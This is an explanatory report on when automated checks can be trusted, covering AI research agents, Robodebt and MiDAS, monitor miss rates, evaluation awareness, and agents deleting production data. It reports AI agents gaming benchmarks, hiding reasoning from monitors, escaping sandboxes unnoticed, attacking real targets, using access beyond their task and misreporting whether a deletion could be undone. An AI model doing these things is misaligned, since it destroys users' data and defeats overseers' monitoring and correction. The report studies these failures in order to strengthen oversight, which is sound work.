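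Chen and colleagues scored every method on three to five benchmarks and combined the results so that a method scored zero if it failed to improve even one of them. They also tested methods on a benchmark hidden from the agents, and the top-scoring method improved it for all ten faults. The gains mostly held up in open-ended conversations with an AI auditor and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents' success varied widely by fault, with their best method closing 82% of the gap to a perfect score on deception but only 26% on flattery.

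Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts. If luck alone moved scores by about three points, the best of 150 methods with no real effect would appear to gain about eight. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the score and preserved the model's general abilities, so the human baseline for those faults was weak. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

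In an April 2026 experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to teach it. Two of the researchers spent seven days refining four published methods and recovered 23% of the performance lost by using the weak teacher. Nine Claude agents then recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, but did not significantly improve Claude Sonnet 4 when the company tried it with its own training systems. Anthropic tested only one idea at that scale, so this is weak evidence that the others would fail too.

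The agents also looked for shortcuts. In the April experiment, one agent found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and ignored the weak teacher. In the August experiment, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

How well the methods worked on other benchmarks depended on the metric used to score them. When Chen and colleagues scored one team on a single benchmark for hidden instructions, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed only 2% of the gap on one related benchmark and made results 12% worse on another. Three other teams, each scored on one benchmark for resisting harmful requests, also improved on their own benchmark but on average gained almost nothing on others. This looks much like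 the over-optimisation Gao and colleagues described, except that a research team is optimising the metric instead of a training process.

Using several benchmarks helped a great deal but did not remove the problem. On deception, the AI auditor scored untrained models 7.5, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking lowered this to 5.4, while the winning method lowered it to 5.7, so the progress from the middle of the ranking to the top produced no measurable gain in the audit.

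The check on general abilities had a similar weakness. Models became worse at following detailed instructions under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five cases. All ten methods still passed the check, because the test was too small to reject a method for a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

### Do the two papers conflict?

Chen and colleagues mostly write about different tasks from Bowkis and colleagues, who had warned about tasks that existing benchmarks can't measure. Partly because of that warning, Chen and colleagues chose faults that benchmarks can measure, and they acknowledge that their results may not extend to tasks without such measures. An agent can be very good at raising a well-designed score and still be a poor judge of whether a model is safe.

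The concern raised by Bowkis and colleagues does apply when someone uses the successful research as evidence of safety. People had to decide that the benchmarks represented deception well enough, which is the kind of judgement they worry about. The agents' methods were also far from independent. On flattery, 98% of them used the same basic approach, so a hundred such methods would provide evidence closer to that of one study than of a hundred. Claude Opus 4.8 also monitored the agents' code, so copies of one model were checking one another. If they share blind spots, the true rate of cheating was higher than 2.4%.

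Chen and colleagues also ran a small version of the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, the Opus model's safety score in the AI audit reached 65%, close to the released model's 72% and impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise that score, so the audit was no longer an independent test. A developer would need a new audit, preferably with a judge from outside the Claude family, before counting the 65% as evidence that the model was safe.

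Researchers could test the disputed premise directly. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. If the collection also included errors that agents make without being told to, and a matching set of papers written by people, the test would show whether reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest giving agents research projects that people finished after the agents' training data ended, so that the right conclusions are known but the agents can't have read them.

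## Data requirements before a check is automated

Australia and Michigan both automated accusations against people on benefits, and thorough reviews of whether the accusations were right came years later.

### Robodebt

An Australian's benefit entitlement depends on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures cover a whole year. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began a scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It spread each person's annual income from tax records evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with the income they had reported. The scheme applied this fixed rule without any AI.

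Suppose someone earns A$26,000 from July to December, then loses the job and lives on benefits from January to June. They earn A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, but averaging turns this into A$1,000 in all 26. The person truthfully reported no income while on benefits, yet each of those reports appears to be A$1,000 too low. Suppose also that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rule). The person would then seem to have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight and to owe A$5,850, when they actually owe nothing.

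Staff could have caught such mistakes by asking employers for payslips, but the scheme removed most human checking and left people to disprove their debts. A clerk who relied on averaging would have made the same mistake in each case, but more slowly.

In 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme's use of averaging neither produced accurate results nor complied with the law. In a preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called averaging "patently unreliable" when not supported by other evidence. According to InDaily's *'Freight train of misery'* (2023), the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) notes that in 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

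### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to decide who qualified for benefits and who had committed fraud. MiDAS seems to have applied fixed rules rather than AI. The state fined some innocent people tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that it was wrong in 93% of the cases the state reviewed. The state reviewed only some of the cases, so 93% is not the error rate for all 53,633, though critics often say that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time.

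Other counts give different error rates. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of appeals, but innocent people are more likely to appeal. In 2017 the state was reviewing about 28,000 findings from 2013 to 2015. By May it had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If MiDAS wrongly accused at least 20,000 people, as Open Minds reports, at least 37% of the 53,633 findings were wrong.

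The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. Their appeals could have exposed the problem early. Without them, anyone who judged MiDAS by the number of successful appeals would have thought it was working well. In August 2017 the state was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

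### Five requirements

An organisation that wants software to take over a check should first be able to show that:

1. the inputs measure the thing that the check judges;
2. the data are still current when the software acts;
3. it has enough real failures, labelled independently of the software, to estimate the miss rate;
4. it has measured errors at the volume the software will handle, and separately for each type of case;
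5. the software has been through a trial that recorded its decisions without carrying them out.

The first two concern the data behind each decision. The others concern the evidence that the decisions are good.

### Inputs that measure the right thing

Even accurate tax figures were the wrong data for Robodebt, because they showed annual income and the decision depended on fortnightly income.

A designer can look for this flaw without collecting data, by trying to think of two cases that deserve different decisions but look identical to the software. A person who earned A$1,000 every fortnight has the same tax record as the person who earned A$26,000 in six months. If 60 of every 100 people with that record worked steadily and 40 did not, even the best rule would be wrong about 40 of them. Adding payslips to the data would reduce these errors, which more computing power could not do.

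The same problem arises when software monitors an AI agent. The monitor can read the agent's actions, the reasoning the agent writes as it works, or both. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the reasoning did better than those that saw only actions. But the reasoning is useful only if the agent has to write down its plans.

That is becoming less true. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models before release, reports that several properties that monitors rely on are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on these findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier model could solve only six-minute problems.

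Newer models were also better at following instructions to leave a topic out of their reasoning, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. These tests show what models can do on request, not how often they hide anything in ordinary use. Still, designers can no longer assume that what an agent writes will be different when it has a harmful plan.

### Data that are still current

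Data can be correct when software reads them and wrong by the time it acts, as when AWS's slow program relied on a check it had made before a newer plan arrived. Suppose an agent lists 100 unused branches and deletes them a month later. If 1% of unused branches come back into use each day, about 26 of the 100 are now in use:

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26

Checking each branch again just before deleting it would prevent nearly all of these mistakes. Automation helps here because a program can check and delete a branch within a second, while a person might take a week to work through the list.

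Old data also make mistakes harder to correct. Someone who received a Robodebt letter in 2016 about income in 2010–11 needed five-year-old payslips to disprove it.

A monitor's measured error rate also goes out of date. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A company that measured its monitor on the earlier models and then upgraded its agents would have been relying on a miss rate less than a third of the actual rate, even though the monitor hadn't changed.

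AISI used a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, so the released model may do less. But the direction of change is still a good reason to measure a monitor again with every new model, especially since Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of these properties were weakening faster than they had expected.

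### Enough known failures

The 17% miss rate of Claude Code's guard comes from nine misses in 52 cases, so luck matters a lot. A common way to show this is to list every true miss rate *p* that could plausibly have produced the result, using the condition

|0.173 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 52)

The 95% confidence interval for the share of overstepping commands the guard misses runs from about 9% to 30%, or from one in eleven to nearly one in three.

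A perfect score also leaves doubt about the true miss rate. A check with miss rate *p* catches all of *n* failures with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if the guard had caught all 52 commands, its true miss rate could still have been about 6%. A developer needs about 300 failures with no misses to show that a miss rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

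Finding 300 real failures takes a lot of work. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, people have to label about 300,000 commands to find that many, which takes 5,000 hours at one minute per command.

Labelling only flagged commands would be much quicker, but it wouldn't reveal the harmful commands that the monitor missed. Suppose a monitor catches 80 harmful commands out of 100,000, and reviewers then check a random 1,000 of the commands it let through and find nothing wrong. By the same arithmetic, up to 0.3% of the unflagged commands, or about 300, could be harmful, so the monitor's miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 79%.

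The most serious failures are rarer still. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had given them access. The search, which was run by AI and covered about 141,000 transcripts, led Anthropic to three incidents. A fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked.

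Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This result is reassuring about the models, but it is weaker evidence that the search is reliable. The search could catch all four known incidents and still have a true miss rate of up to 53%, and Anthropic knew about the four when it designed the search.

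Planted failures can bring the sample up to the required size, but they test only for the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant. The labels also have to come from evidence that the software did not use. A second official looking at the same averaged income would probably have agreed with Robodebt, so the two judgements would have counted as one piece of evidence, like AI safety studies that all rest on the same assumption. When Michigan's agency promised in 2015 that employees would double-check MiDAS, the value of that promise depended on whether they would call the employer or just reread the screen.

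### Errors by volume and type of case

A check's average error rate can change even if the check stays the same. Suppose a guard wrongly blocks 0.2% of routine commands and 10% of commands that affect shared systems. If 5% of commands affect shared systems, its overall false alarm rate is 0.7%. If the team then gives its agents more responsibility and that share rises to 30%, the overall rate rises to 3.1%. The team could have predicted this if it had measured the false alarm rate separately for each type of command.

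Robodebt's income averaging worked well for people with steady jobs, so a test on a random sample of taxpayers would have made the method look far better than it was for people who moved on and off benefits. Michigan's reviews reversed 93% of the fraud findings in one batch and 47.5% in another, which also shows how much the type of case can matter.

AISI's 45% figure for unnoticed escapes needs similar care because it covers only the runs in which Mythos 5.2 tried to escape. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The 45% figure is the relevant one for a company worried about an agent that has already decided to escape, while the 16% figure measures how often unnoticed escapes happened in the test overall. Neither figure shows that the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

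High volume includes types of cases that a small test missed. If one in 100,000 commands is of a certain dangerous kind, a test with 10,000 commands has a 90% chance of containing none. A company whose agents issue a million commands a day can expect about ten.

Developers should also measure the whole system they plan to use. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about an earlier Mythos model, three days after publication to clarify that its testers had attacked one key component of a monitoring system, not the full system. A component that works well can still miss an incident if it never receives the right transcripts, as happened in Anthropic's first search.

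### A trial that only records decisions

In a record-only trial, the software records a decision on every case, but people still make the decisions that take effect. Afterwards, someone works out the right answer for a random sample of cases. The sample must include cases where the software and the people agreed, because both may have been wrong.

Such a trial can expose a terrible system quickly. If 93% of a system's fraud findings are wrong, a random sample of ten will include at least six wrong ones more than 999 times in 1,000. Even if only 37% are wrong, which is the minimum for MiDAS, a sample of ten will include at least one wrong finding 99% of the time. A few phone calls to employers before the first letters went out could have been enough to stop the launch.

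A record-only trial is much less informative about how others will respond to the software. An agent that is actually blocked may look for another way to reach the same result, and an attacker may learn what the monitor ignores. Neither happens when the block is only logged, so after a successful trial it is sensible to let the software act on a small share of cases.

The trial also lets people's mistakes continue while it runs. This is a better reason to keep the trial short than to skip it, especially if the software might perform worse than people do.

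### When a model suspects a test

Measured error rates are useful only if agents behave in tests as they do in real work. AISI found that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told they were monitored, so announcing a monitor can also reduce the data available to it.

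A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently. If the suspicion does change its behaviour, though, a large test can provide only as much evidence as a small one. Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 runs of a test. Normally this would suggest a misbehaviour rate below 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 runs and might have behaved well for that reason, only the other 40 are evidence of how it behaves in real work, and they are compatible with a rate of about 7%.

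*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic examined activity inside Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and had a judge score the results. The scores indicated that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

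It is hard to guess how a model's belief that it is in a simulation will affect its behaviour. During an AISI security test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. This belief made an attack easier to justify. But the model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think it is in a simulation.

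Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 was less inclined to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). That could reflect better training or a better ability to detect tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI had already disagreed over those two explanations when other newer models behaved better than Mythos 5.

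To find out whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, researchers could give it the same task many times and randomly vary only the clues that it is a test. Simply comparing runs where the model was suspicious with runs where it wasn't would not answer the question, because the scenarios that look most like tests may also contain the strongest temptations to misbehave. If the misbehaviour rate stayed the same in the experiment, developers could trust their other tests more. If it changed, they would at least know whether to raise or lower their estimates.

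Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that test awareness may be more common than the company believed. That month, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents in security tests, which happened while its models were supposedly in a simulation.

### How good the data have to be

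An organisation can examine whether a check's inputs measure the right thing in an afternoon, so requiring this before launch causes little delay. It is fair to object to requiring thousands of labelled failures before every launch, because nobody has perfect data and an organisation that waits for it keeps its old check, which may be worse. The example of the person who worked for half the year needs no data, and it would have been enough to show that averaging alone could not establish a debt.

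How many failures a developer needs depends on the decision. Anthropic's paid testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. If the guard would replace someone that inattentive, 52 commands are enough to choose the guard, because it would be much better whether it misses 9% or 30%. The testers saw different and more obvious dangers, so they would probably have done no better on the 52. But if the guard would replace a careful reviewer who misses 15%, the same data are not enough to tell which is better.

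Organisations can also automate only the part of a check for which they have good data. Michigan could have let MiDAS approve straightforward claims and sent every suspected fraud case to staff who could call the employer. This would have saved the state less money, but a person would have reviewed each case before anyone was accused of fraud.

AISI took a similarly practical approach after Mythos 5's attack. It paused its riskiest security tests and named three changes to make first: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of test design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it had made all three by 1 October and could resume most of its testing, although more work remained. It is too early to know whether the changes were enough, but AISI had stated its requirements in advance, and the list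 was short enough to finish in about two months.

For some failures, no realistic amount of testing will be enough. Anthropic knows of four incidents in 481 million transcripts, so it cannot collect the 300 it would need to show that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of them. A developer in that position has to assume that the monitor will miss some incidents, and has to limit the damage an agent can do before anyone notices.

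## Reversibility and limits on the speed of automated action

How much damage an agent does before anyone notices depends partly on its speed, and how much of that damage lasts depends on whether people can undo it. Calling an action "reversible" is too vague, because a deletion that is easy to undo on Monday may be permanent by Thursday. It is more useful to ask whether anyone can undo the effect, how long they have to do it, how much work or money it would take, and whether somebody will notice in time.

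### Five mistakes compared

| Mistake | Can anyone undo it? | By when? | At what cost? | Will somebody notice in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a database that has a separate backup | Yes, except for entries made since the backup | Before the backup expires | Some hours of downtime | Almost certainly, because the service stops |
| Deleting a database that has no backup | Only by rebuilding it from other records | Before those records disappear too | Weeks of work, or the whole business | Yes, but noticing doesn't bring it back |
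| Publishing a password | The owner can change the password but can't recall copied data | Before a stranger uses it, perhaps within minutes | Little for the password, possibly a lot for the data | Often not, because a thief has no reason to reveal the theft |
| Collecting a debt that nobody owed | The agency can return the money but not a home someone lost | Before the person runs short of money | Refunds and staff time | The person does, but the agency may not listen |
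| Wrongly judging an AI model safe and releasing it | The developer can withdraw the model but can't undo harm it has done | Before serious misuse | Lost sales and a new assessment | Perhaps not, because the assessment was the check |

A command's name is a poor guide to whether anyone can reverse it, because the same command can delete a database that has a backup or one that doesn't. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, ran controlled experiments with files, code repositories and a database. Recovery depended on whether the earlier version had been saved, what had changed since, and which recovery method they used.

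*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends judging an action's reversibility by whether its consequences can be undone, since cancelling a command does not remove data that someone has already copied. It also separates effects that people can reverse from those they can only compensate for. A wrongful debt belongs partly in the second group. Robodebt's refunds came years after some people had paid, and a refund does not make up for going without the money in between.

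A wrong safety assessment is the hardest of the five to correct. The developer can switch the model off within hours if it runs on the developer's own servers, but if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), other people will keep their copies. If the model has already helped to assess its successor, the developer also has to repeat that assessment work. The correction can't start until somebody realises that the assessment was wrong, which may take a serious incident.

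### How many actions are irreversible

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives the best-known estimate, that 0.8% of AI agents' actions are irreversible. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single steps such as editing a file or sending a message, from its business customers' traffic. A Claude model read each one in context and judged whether anyone could reverse it. To protect customers' privacy, Anthropic's staff did not read the underlying data, but they checked the classifications against internal data where they could.

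The method classified each call separately, so it could miss harm caused by a combination of calls. Deleting a database is reversible while a backup exists, and deleting an old backup is harmless while the database exists, so a classifier could pass both deletions even though together they destroy the data. The sample also gives extra weight to long coding jobs with many small file edits, which probably lowers the share. The classifier also could not distinguish real work from tests.

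At a rate of 0.8%, an agent that takes 200 actions over a long job would take 1.6 irreversible ones on average. The number varies between agents, because some send emails all day and others never do.

The tools' own labels are not yet reliable enough to replace such estimates. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes of reversibility. Their classes differed from the existing labels for 118 of the 481 tools where they could compare the two. A reviewer working with AI help then rated 148 tools and matched their classes on only 75.

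Few designers seem to have planned for undoing an agent's mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memories and other stored data between tasks, found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to roll back changes. Even fewer included a way to reverse effects outside the agent, such as a payment.

### AI agents that deleted data

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI agent from Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing it. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, despite a freeze on all changes. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's instructions, a rollback covers database changes. Lemkin tried it anyway and recovered the data, according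 to the engineer Jack Vanlightly.

Lemkin could easily have believed the agent and given up. An agent that has just made a serious mistake is a poor source of advice on whether people can fix it. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and developing a mode that lets the agent plan but not act.

*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), describes a case from February 2026 that began with an attempt to clean up a smaller mistake. Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud computers according to a record of what already exists. The record was on an old laptop, so Terraform ran as if nothing existed and began building duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and asked Claude Code to delete the duplicates.

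During the clean-up, Grigorev gave the agent the old record for comparison. The agent loaded it in place of the new one and ran a command that deletes everything in the loaded record. The old record listed the live platform, so the command destroyed the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups. AWS found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours later.

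Grigorev took the blame. Claude had advised keeping the new project separate from the course platform, but Grigorev wanted to save $5 to $10 a month. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform cannot delete and runs destructive commands by hand. Every night, software restores the latest backup and reads from it to confirm that it works. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends that a rollback be a tested procedure rather than an informal instruction.

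In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and that it deleted the database with one command in nine seconds. The agent was working on something else when it found an access key on the user's machine. The key gave it control of the whole account at Railway, which hosted the data.

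Anyone who deleted the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. But Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, that a deletion command sent directly by a program took effect immediately. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable, and Crane believed the newest usable one was three months old.

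Railway also keeps copies at another site in case a data centre fails. It restored the data within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). MITSMR Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that PocketOS still suffered more than 30 hours of disruption. Railway now delays all deletions by 48 hours, no matter how the command is sent, and also delays the deletion of backups.

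Several other cases also depended on where the spare copy was:

- In late 2025 Google's coding tool Antigravity wiped a user's entire D drive and bypassed the Recycle Bin, according to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025). The files were unrecoverable, but Slashdot's *Google's Vibe Coding Platform Deletes Entire Drive* (2025) adds that the user had most of them on another drive.
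- In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data, as Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports.
- In November 2026 Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes during a job that involved renumbering pages. The online storage service Dropbox still had recoverable copies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

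People got their data back when there was a copy that the agent's command could not reach. Grigorev and Crane were lucky, because they recovered theirs from providers' copies that neither of them had planned on using. We can't estimate from these stories how often agents delete data for good, because a file restored in a minute rarely makes the news and a company that loses its records may keep quiet.

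Some of the stories are also wrong. In October 2026 a Swedish newspaper reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished reality series. According to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026), the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that human error was the cause and that no AI was involved. The backup had failed, but the raw footage survived, so the series could be edited again for release in 2027.

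### Four ways to limit the damage

Suppose an agent closes 5,000 inactive customer accounts a day and normally gets 1% of them wrong. Staff can reopen an account within seven days, after which the company erases the account's data. Then someone introduces a faulty rule, and 30% of the agent's closures are wrong. If nobody notices for a day, the agent wrongly closes 1,500 accounts.

In a staged rollout, the company first tries the new rule on a small share of accounts. At 1% of the normal volume, the agent closes 50 accounts and gets 15 wrong, and staff can reopen all 15 the same day. This catches faults that show up quickly in a small sample but misses ones that take longer to appear, such as wrongly closing the accounts of customers who log in only once every three months.

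A staged rollout also fails if the company judges the results badly. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates* simulated agents that propose changes to themselves, with an evaluator that could be too optimistic. At the highest level of optimism, a simple approval rule let harmful changes through in 2,997 of 3,000 runs. Raising the sample size from 5,000 to 80,000 did not help, because a larger sample does not correct the evaluator's bias. A stricter rule let no harmful changes through, though with the smallest samples it failed to approve some useful ones.

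A rate limit caps how many actions an automated system may take in a given time, and it works even when nobody suspects a problem. If the agent could close only 500 accounts a day, the faulty rule would produce 150 wrong closures in the first day instead of 1,500. The cap that AWS promised for its failover software serves the same purpose.

But a rate limit has to apply to the right quantity. PocketOS lost its database to a single command, so a cap on the number of commands would have made no difference. A rule that no agent may delete more than 1% of the records in a day would have prevented the loss.

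A circuit breaker stops a process automatically when a measurement reveals a fault, as when an exchange halts trading after a steep fall. Suppose the company emails each customer whose account it closes, and half of those it has wronged object within an hour. Normally one closure in 200 draws an objection, but under the faulty rule about 15 in 100 do. If the agent is set to stop once five of any 100 customers object, it will stop within about an hour and a half, after roughly 94 wrong closures. The breaker can't catch mistakes that nobody complains about. It also needs a system that can stop safely, which is true of account closures but not of failover, because switching failover off leaves customers less protected.

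Returning control to a person helps when the right decision depends on something only people know, such as which branches the user meant. Anthropic lets users of Claude Code's auto mode list actions that must always wait for their approval, such as publishing code. A simple rule checks only how a command begins, so it misses the same action written another way. Anthropic therefore also offers a check that reads the whole command.

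Anthropic also instructs the guard model that a general request such as "clean up the repo" is not permission to overwrite a project's history. In some of the misses described earlier, the guard accepted this kind of vague request as permission, so requiring approval for hard-to-reverse actions is safer than trusting the guard to judge what the user wanted.

People who take over also need a manageable amount of work. If the company's staff can decide on 300 closures a day, the other 4,700 have to wait. That is fine for inactive accounts, but an organisation should work out beforehand which tasks can't wait and what will happen to them.

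### A speed limit based on undo capacity

A simple rule ties the permitted speed of an automated process to people's ability to repair its mistakes:

actions per day ≤ mistakes that staff can reverse per day / share of actions that are wrong

If staff can reopen 50 accounts a day and 1% of closures are wrong, the agent can close up to 50 / 0.01 = 5,000 accounts a day before mistakes accumulate faster than staff can reverse them. The company can raise this limit by reducing mistakes or making them easier to reverse. For example, a tool that let the same staff reopen 500 accounts a day would raise the limit to 50,000.

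The rule comes from arithmetic rather than field evidence. A limit of 5,000 closures a day is too high for daily use because staff, like the busy reviewer in the queueing model, would have no spare time to clear a backlog. At 4,000 a day, they could also repair ten mistakes from the backlog. The error rate is uncertain. If the company found ten mistakes in a sample of 1,000 closures, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.8%, which would lower the limit from 5,000 to about 2,800.

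The rule also assumes that somebody notices each mistake before the seven days are up. Suppose one wronged customer in ten notices too late, and the company is willing to lose one account for good each week. A second limit then applies:

actions per day ≤ permanent mistakes accepted per day / (share of actions that are wrong × share of mistakes noticed too late)

This gives (1/7) / (0.01 × 0.1), or about 143 closures a day. The company has to obey the lower of the two limits, so it could go faster by keeping the data for longer, but not by hiring more staff to reopen accounts. If a 90-day window cut the share of customers who notice too late to one in 1,000, the second limit would rise to about 14,000, and the limit of 5,000 would apply again. However, customers who wanted their data erased would also wait longer.

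The second limit also works for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email. The first rule would forbid an agent to send any emails, because staff can't reverse them. But an email with a wrong date does little harm, so a company might accept ten such emails a day. It would accept far fewer that reveal a customer's medical records.

Both limits are set as if mistakes arrived at a steady rate, but many small, reversible errors can cause lasting harm when they arrive close together. After the faulty rule wrongly closes 1,500 accounts, staff can reopen only 350 in seven days, even if the agent stops completely. The other 1,150 customers lose their data, although staff could have reversed any one of those closures in a few minutes.

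A company can prepare for this by building a way to reverse many actions at once. Reopening all 5,000 accounts from that day would restore the 1,500 closed by mistake and do little harm, since the agent can close the other 3,500 again later. Restoring a whole database does more harm, because it also discards whatever customers and staff have entered since the backup. If bulk reversal is impossible, the safest course is to allow no more than 350 closures before checking a sample, so that staff could repair the damage even if every closure were wrong.

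### When waiting does the damage

Limits on the speed of automated action can backfire during an attack. If a stranger finds a published password within five minutes and the security team takes half an hour to approve a response, the data may be taken before anyone acts. The delay then causes harm that can't be undone, as delaying an urgent security patch can.

Most of this conflict disappears if the limits depend on how easily an action can be undone. Software can suspend a password immediately, because the owner can switch it back on if the suspension was a mistake. Deleting the owner's account can wait. In Abdelwahab's words, Railway tries to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends more evidence and more independent review for actions that are harder to repair.

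When software suspends accounts quickly, an attacker who learns what triggers a suspension could set off false alarms and lock out a company's staff. Capping how many accounts the software can suspend in an hour would limit the damage, as would keeping a few emergency accounts that it cannot suspend.

Sometimes the only quick protection is irreversible, as when a company wipes a stolen laptop by remote command. If the laptop's files are backed up, the company loses little by wiping it and should do so at once. If they aren't, the company has to choose between losing the files and letting a thief read them. Making backups therefore lets people act faster in an emergency.

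### Losing the skill to take over

Repairs depend on people who know how to make them, and automation gives those people less practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the easy tasks and leave people the ones too hard to automate. Operators lose skill through lack of use, but have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual. They also need time to work out what state the process is in.

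Bainbridge warned that later operators of an automated plant would never acquire the skills that the first operators had gained from running it by hand. The most successful automated systems rarely need people to step in, so they might need the most spending on training. Bainbridge suggested that operators regularly take manual control or practise on a simulator.

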